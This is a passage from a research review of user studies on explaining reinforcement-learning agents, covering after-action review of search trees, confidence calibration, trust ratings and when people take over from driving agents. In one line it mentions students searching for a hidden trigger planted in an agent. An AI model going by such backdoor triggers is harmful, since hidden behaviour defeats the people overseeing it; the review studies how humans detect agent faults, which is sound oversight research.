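Participants also missed events they considered important. Players built new bases eight times during the game, and eight of the ten pairs listed at least three of these events as key decisions, but only one pair listed all eight. Fighting usually distracted them. After it began, participants almost stopped noting scouting, although the players continued to scout and participants had said scouting mattered. Some pairs rewound often to avoid missing things, and one took over an hour to review the 16 minutes.

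A search tree adds thousands of imagined states to the record of a game. If people overlook a base being built in a single real game, they are likely to overlook many errors in a tree unless something directs their attention to them.

### After-action review

The Oregon State researchers borrowed a procedure from the US Army, which developed after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted it for a person assessing an AI agent. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. The assessor then repeats four steps:

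1. Say what should happen in the next round or rounds.
2. Watch, and describe what happened.
3. Explain why it happened, then study the agent's own explanation.
4. Say what the agent should have done differently.

Eleven students tried this procedure on a Tug of War game, using search trees printed on paper. Many said it kept their thinking organised, though some found the questions repetitive. Several read too much into the trees. One felt "certain" the agent was trying to destroy a particular base, and another described a plan they believed the agent had followed from the beginning. The trees extended only two waves ahead, so they could not have shown a long-term plan.

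*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports the same study and a second one, the only study in this group to vary whether people saw predicted futures. All 22 participants in the second study followed the review procedure and watched the same agent make the same decisions. Half saw a "model-free" explanation, which listed possible purchases with the agent's estimated chance of winning for each. The other half saw a "model-based" explanation, which added the enemy's replies and the predicted states. Using one agent for both explanations was a good choice because two separately trained agents would have made different decisions.

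The researchers went through the participants' written answers and counted statements that drew on the explanation.

| Kind of statement | Purchases and values only | Predicted futures as well |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a fault or confusing explanation | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

People also reported different kinds of faults depending on what they saw. Those who saw only purchases and values disagreed with the agent's strategy, as in "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?" Some who saw predicted futures made similar complaints, but others checked the predictions against what happened next. One wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong." Another noticed that the agent kept predicting an attack in the bottom lane when the enemy was strengthening the top lane.

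An advantage of showing predicted futures is that people can test them against later events and find errors that don't break any rule. However, some apparent errors may not be errors, because the tree shows the enemy purchase that the agent considers most damaging, and a cautious player may prepare for an attack that never comes. A predicted state is easier to test if the enemy acts as shown in the tree.

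The totals do not show that people with predicted futures understood the agent better, since they had more material to comment on and people without predicted futures could not report a false prediction. Dodge and colleagues state that the sample was too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, and that the study provides little or no evidence about whether participants' ideas of the agent were accurate or useful.

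Of the ten participants with predicted futures who have screen recordings, five also barely explored the trees and only moved around the picture or zoomed. The interface opened the future for the agent's preferred purchase by default, but users had to click to see the futures for the others. These five therefore never saw the predicted consequences of a purchase that the agent rejected, which is the part of the tree most like a what-if rollout. They had only two minutes with each tree, so some might have explored further with more time.

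### The same tree with two review procedures

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, with 65 participants. All of them saw the same game, search trees and faults, and only the review procedure differed, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing predicted futures.

Participants had played real-time strategy games but had never taken an AI course. They all predicted the agent's move at two points in the game, watched what it did, and then marked problems in its search tree. The 33 people in the after-action review group also had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and to answer similar questions about every problem they marked. They could label each problem, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 could move around the tree freely and answered fewer questions.

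The trees contained ten known faults. All were based on errors the agent had made, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot studies could rarely find the subtler ones. In one exaggerated fault, the agent predicted it would have 21 marines in a lane where it had four marine buildings. In another, buying two marine buildings instead of one cut its estimated chance of winning from over 99% to 0.1%. The researchers also removed most of each tree, leaving five of the 20 purchases at the first step.

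Participants could earn one point for locating a fault and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. Recall is the points earned divided by the maximum of 20, and precision is the points earned divided by twice the number of reports. A person who earned 5 points from 12 reports would have a recall of 25% and a precision of 21%.

| Average per person | After-action review | No after-action review |
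|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were significant, though the difference in precision was only barely so (p = 0.046). Recall was about three times as high in the review group, and the difference plausibly lies between 9 and 22 percentage points. Khanna and colleagues describe this group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

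The result is strong evidence that the procedure helps people find errors in a search tree, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. The review group spent significantly more time on both decisions, so its members may have found more faults because they looked for longer. The questions, the labels and the fixed order could each also have contributed. People who labelled problems with ideas from the game, AI or arithmetic tended to score higher. Some found errors by counting units and checking whether the totals made sense, but more capable participants may also have both scored higher and chosen more precise labels.

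The experiment does not measure how much the predicted futures helped, because every participant had them. It does show that a search tree alone is not enough. People who had the tree but not the full procedure earned only 8% of the available points, even though the researchers had enlarged most of the faults and trimmed the tree to the parts containing them. The review group still missed more than three-quarters. Two-hour sessions probably left too little time, and the researchers deliberately did not define what counted as a problem.

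Low precision is harder to interpret because a report counted as correct only if it matched one of the ten known faults. Participants may have reported some real errors that were not on the list, since this kind of agent often made impossible predictions in the game that Lam and colleagues analysed.

Researchers could measure the value of the predicted futures by giving everyone the same review procedure but showing the search tree to only half of them. A fair test would ask a question both groups could answer, such as in which new situations the agent will choose badly. Singh and colleagues did something similar when they asked people with and without images of the agent's expectations why it had failed to make coffee. Scoring people on finding false predictions would not work, because those without the tree would have no predictions to inspect. A third group could watch rollouts from the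 game engine, which would show whether people learn more from the agent's predictions or from what would actually happen.

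## Confidence, trust and whether they match accuracy

Finding an agent's errors is useful only if people act on what they find. For example, a safety driver who knows that a car handles one lane badly must take the wheel in that lane and let the car drive itself in the others. Researchers often ask participants for ratings instead of testing decisions like these.

| Measure | Typical question | What would show that the answer is warranted |
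|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does this explanation have enough detail? | People do better with the explanation than without it |
| Trust rating | Can you count on this agent? | The agent's actual success rate |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer? | Whether the answer is right |
| Reliance | Would you take over here? | Whether the agent would have done worse than you |

Unlike the first three, which are opinions, reliance is a decision. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a set of questionnaires that many of these studies borrow from, describes appropriate reliance as knowing when to depend on a system and when not to, and notes that mistrust can be as justified as trust. A display that makes people trust every agent more is therefore not a success if some of the agents are bad.

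### Preferences for explanations of consequences

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, proposed an early way to answer "why not?" questions with simulated futures. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program answers in four steps:

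1. It gives the user's suggested actions a bonus, Q_I, and adds this to the agent's own Q-values, Q_t, to get Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a). Near the present state, the bonus is large enough for the suggested actions to win.
2. It shrinks the bonus with distance d from the present state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). If σ is two squares, the bonus falls to 37% of its full size two squares away and to 2% four squares away, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
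3. It simulates both policies, using either the known rules of the environment or a world model.
4. It translates the two trajectories into events such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and reports the events that occur on one route but not the other.

The first three steps produce a what-if rollout that favours a whole route instead of imposing a single action that the agent might immediately undo.

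The fourth step depends on which differences the program reports. Suppose the grid robot in B1 has to explain why it did not go right, and the only events are "in the puddle" and "at the exit". Its own route includes the exit, and the alternative includes the puddle and the exit. The shorter explanation lists only events unique to the robot's own route, and here there are none. The longer explanation lists events unique to either route, so it includes the puddle.

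In a survey, 82 people read pairs of example explanations for the monster grid, without seeing the simulated routes, and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent. When asked what had influenced their choices, they favoured explanations that covered the agent's strategy rather than a single action, and those that gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best next move was usually obvious on this grid, so an explanation of one action may have seemed trivial. Some examples gave a contrast and others listed all the consequences, but the paper reports no preference between the two. Narayanan and colleagues later found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones.

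The survey measured only satisfaction, since participants did not have to predict the agent's behaviour or decide whether to rely on it. Later studies give little reason to think that people prefer the most useful explanation. Participants liked the extra detail in ACTER's explanations and became more confident (p = 0.034), but Gajcin and Dusparic found no improvement in the participants' diagnoses. In the second COViz study by Amitai and colleagues, 53% of participants ranked the combined display last, although it produced the most accurate answers.

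### A calibration example

Confidence ratings are easier to check than satisfaction ratings because each one belongs to an answer that is right or wrong. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". With the videos of similar situations, participants were "confident" in 213 answers, of which 55.9% were right, and "very confident" in 58, of which 60.3% were right. Combined, 154 of these 271 answers (57%) were right. With saliency maps, 45 of the 188 answers given these two ratings (24%) were right.

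| Display | Confident or very confident answers, out of 400 | Right among these | Right among the other answers | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 271 | 57% | 46% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 180 | 37% | 34% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 220 | 28% | 30% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% | 22% | 3.23 |

The study did not ask participants to give their confidence as a probability, so measuring their overconfidence requires assigning probabilities to the words they chose. If "confident" means a 75% chance of being right and "very confident" means 90%, people should have got about 78% of these answers right with the videos and 79% with the saliency maps. On these assumptions, they were overconfident by 21 percentage points with the videos and 55 with the maps.

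On a more generous reading, "confident" means only "more likely right than wrong". By that standard, the people who saw videos were not overconfident as a group, although 43% of their confident answers were wrong. The people who saw saliency maps were overconfident on any reasonable reading, since their confident answers were right about as often as random guesses.

People were better calibrated with the videos than with the maps because the videos raised accuracy by more than they raised confidence. People were confident in 68% of their answers with the videos and 47% with the maps. With the maps, they gave fewer confident answers but were confidently wrong more often, 143 times against 117.

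People whose confidence matches their accuracy on average may still be unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. With the videos, confident answers were right 11 percentage points more often than the rest. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points if all the answers are independent, and larger if they are not, so this is only moderate evidence that confidence was related to accuracy. With the other three displays, the difference was between −2 and +3 points, so a developer using them would have gained almost no accuracy by acting only on confident answers.

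Towers and colleagues also asked for overall ratings of each display, but these were a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated the sentence naming the next action almost as highly for understanding as the video, although their accuracy with it was 24 points lower. The reward forecasts received the lowest rating but produced the second-highest accuracy. Unlike the forecasts, the sentence is easy to read, so participants may have rated how easily they understood the display, although they were asked how well it helped them understand the agent's goal.

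Confidence was also insensitive to accuracy in the COViz experiments. In the first study, average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.04 out of 5 for rollouts, reward bars and the two combined, while accuracy ranged from 42% to 64%.

### Higher trust in an agent that fails

In the coffee experiment, Singh and colleagues found that people who saw the expected states reported higher trust (p ≈ 0.034), higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.0036) and lower mental workload (p < 0.001) than the control group. The trust result is odd because everyone had just watched the agents fail in all four scenarios. If the ratings were about the agents, the people who better understood why the agents failed also trusted them more.

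It is unclear whether the trust statements were about the agents. Singh and colleagues predicted higher "trust in the agent", but the only trust statement they quote is "I am wary of the tool". The satisfaction questions, which came from the same source, were about the "Error Reports", the videos and images that participants used to diagnose each failure. Participants could easily have taken "the tool" to mean these reports. If so, higher trust would be justified, because the expected states helped people diagnose the failures.

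The source of the questions leaves room for this confusion. *Metrics for Explainable AI* provides eight statements, most with the placeholder "[tool]", which researchers replace with the name of their own system. One is that the tool "can perform the task better than a novice human user", which means something different for a coffee-making agent than for an error report. According to the paper, the scale also assumes considerable experience with the system and is better suited to a period of use than to the moments after an explanation. Participants in Singh and colleagues' study had spent about 15 minutes on the four scenarios.

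If participants were answering about the agent, the explanations may have encouraged misplaced trust, but if they were answering about the reports, they correctly recognised a useful diagnostic aid. Separate questions about the agent and the reports would have resolved this ambiguity. It would have been better still to ask about a specific case, such as whether participants would let the agent work in a rearranged kitchen.

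### Ratings that favoured the worse explanation

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested directly whether ratings identify the explanation that helps people most. They used a nutrition task that did not involve reinforcement learning. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

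In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions, and 65 of them saw the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making their own decisions** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
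| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions trusted the AI more with ingredient lists (p = 0.01), and most of them preferred the lists. But with the lists, they caught significantly fewer of the AI's errors (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking the ingredients took too much effort, so people accepted the AI's advice. They may also have assumed that an AI whose reasoning was harder to follow was more competent.

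The ratings partly matched accuracy. People trusted the AI more when it gave any explanation than when it gave none, and they also made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%). But they would have scored about 74% by following the AI every time.

The experiment also challenges the use of prediction tests to evaluate explanations. Participants who predicted the AI's decisions did equally well with both explanations, so their scores did not show that one would help people catch more errors. Their trust ratings also favoured the opposite explanation from the ratings in the decision task. Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it. Most experiments on reinforcement-learning agents use prediction tasks, so they may overestimate how much a display would help a busy operator. The two tasks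 used separate groups of people, but a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. Of 11 people who described their reasoning while doing the decision task, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them pay more attention. The think-aloud sessions with the highway search tool, in which students looked for a hidden trigger, could therefore overstate how well people would use the tool alone.

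Buçinca and colleagues still recommend collecting ratings alongside measures of performance. Judging by the COViz rankings, many users offered all three displays would probably choose a less accurate one, which a developer could not predict from accuracy scores. A developer who learned this from ratings could simplify the combined display or let people reveal it in stages, as Amitai and colleagues suggest.

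Confidence ratings can reveal when people hold strong but false beliefs about an agent. Gyevnar and Towers point out that these people may be worse off than those who saw no explanation. For example, operators who wrongly feel sure they understand a saliency map will not look for other evidence, as they could if they knew the map was confusing. Ratings of confidence in particular answers are therefore the most worth keeping, and ratings of general trust, which researchers rarely compare with anything, are the least.

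### Deciding when to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people whether they would take control from an agent. Their display shows how a policy acts in critical states, where the choice of action matters most. They count a state as critical if the highest Q-value exceeds the average Q-value of all actions by more than a chosen threshold. For the robot in B1, whose Q-values are 6, 4 and 3, the difference is 6 − 4.3 = 1.7.

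The display is meant to help viewers decide when to take over from the policy. If a situation seems critical and the policy handled a similar one correctly in the display, the viewer should let the policy continue. If the situation seems critical but nothing similar appeared in the display, the policy may not have learned that the situation matters, and the viewer should take over.

In the first experiment, 72 people judged policies for the video game Pong. Five groups each saw a hand-built set of critical states. One set was correct, and each of the others had one kind of error. The sixth group read only that the policy won 95% of its games. A wrong action in a critical state lowered all three ratings of the policy sharply compared with the correct set (p < 0.0001), but a missing critical state did not. Viewers seem to notice a mistake much more readily than an omission, although the rule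 depends on both.

People also chose to take over too often. Among those who saw the correct set, almost half said they would take control in a critical state, although they had watched the policy handle a similar one properly. Taking over carried no penalty in the experiment, so they had little reason not to.

The second experiment used two trained policies that steered a car along a simulated highway. Policy A, which had trained for longer, crashed once every 700 time steps on average, and policy B once every 640. B also failed in a few simple situations that A could handle. Each of the 60 participants saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical states, ten random states, or a one-minute recording of ordinary driving. The paper calls the recording a rollout, but it was not a what-if rollout.

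Participants then rated how likely they were to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical. In the critical situations, people who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from policy B than from policy A (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take over from one policy or the other. Trust ratings from the critical-states group showed a similar trend, but it was not significant, so the effect would have been missed if only trust ratings had been collected.

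This is good evidence that critical states help people rely more on the better of two policies, but weaker evidence that they help people take over at the right moments. The reported test combines all seven critical situations, and the paper names only two where B fails and A does not. People could have produced the same result by becoming more wary of B everywhere, even where it drives as well as A. B crashed only about 9% more often overall, and the study did not measure how much extra caution that justifies. Participants also stated what they would do while looking at single situations, and never had to react to a moving car. After seeing critical states, people may even keep trusting a policy in unfamiliar situations where it fails, as they seem to have done in Frost and colleagues' four-room experiment.

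*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) comes closer to testing when people take over from an agent. It describes a person who can take over for a fixed number of steps but incurs a penalty for doing so. Roughly, the person should take over when the expected improvement is larger than the penalty. If the penalty is 3 points, a person who expects to earn 9 should replace an agent that would earn 4 but not one that would earn 8.

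The highway agent drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one, where it only accelerated or only slowed down. The 160 participants watched recordings of five complete drives. The researchers chose the recordings by training a program to imitate the agent from each candidate set, then scoring how well it predicted the agent's actions in other drives. One group saw a high-scoring set and the other a low-scoring set. In each question, participants then compared two paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take control.

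The group with the high-scoring set chose correctly more often (p = 0.02). A summary that suited a simulated viewer also suited people, unlike in Lage and colleagues' grid experiment. But participants had to take over in exactly one of the two scenes, so the study could not detect people who would intervene too often or not at all. It also lacked a group without recordings and a group that saw predicted futures.

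### Reliance after seeing a predicted future

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether people rely on a reinforcement-learning agent or robot more appropriately when they can see its predicted future. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) includes a suitable display but uses it to help train the agent. While a simulated car drives, the supervisor sees its predicted path and takes over if the path leads to a crash. The program trains the agent on each takeover. It also applies the supervisor's correction to the next few predicted states, on the assumption that the correction would have been better than the agent's action there too, so each takeover provides several training examples.

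The predicted path assumes that the agent will repeat its current action for a fixed number of steps, so it is not a rollout of the policy, which might brake or turn before the crash. A supervisor who believes the path may take over from an agent that was about to correct itself. This does little harm during training, when the aim is to collect corrections, but in ordinary use the takeover would be unnecessary.

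Cai and colleagues report that agents learned faster and needed less human help than with an earlier training method. The two methods differ in both how the agent learns and what the supervisor sees, so this comparison cannot show whether the predicted path improved the supervisor's decisions. They also argue that the path spares supervisors from constantly anticipating the agent. That is plausible, but a supervisor who stops anticipating the agent depends on the prediction being right.

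This risk makes it hard to guess how predicted futures would affect reliance. An accurate predicted path gives the supervisor time to prevent a crash that the present scene does not reveal. But if a world model wrongly predicts a clear road, the supervisor may wait longer than they would without any display. The meal study found a difference between its explanations only when the AI was wrong. A test of predicted futures would also need to include false predictions, and count both the crashes people failed to prevent and the times they took over from an agent that was driving safely.
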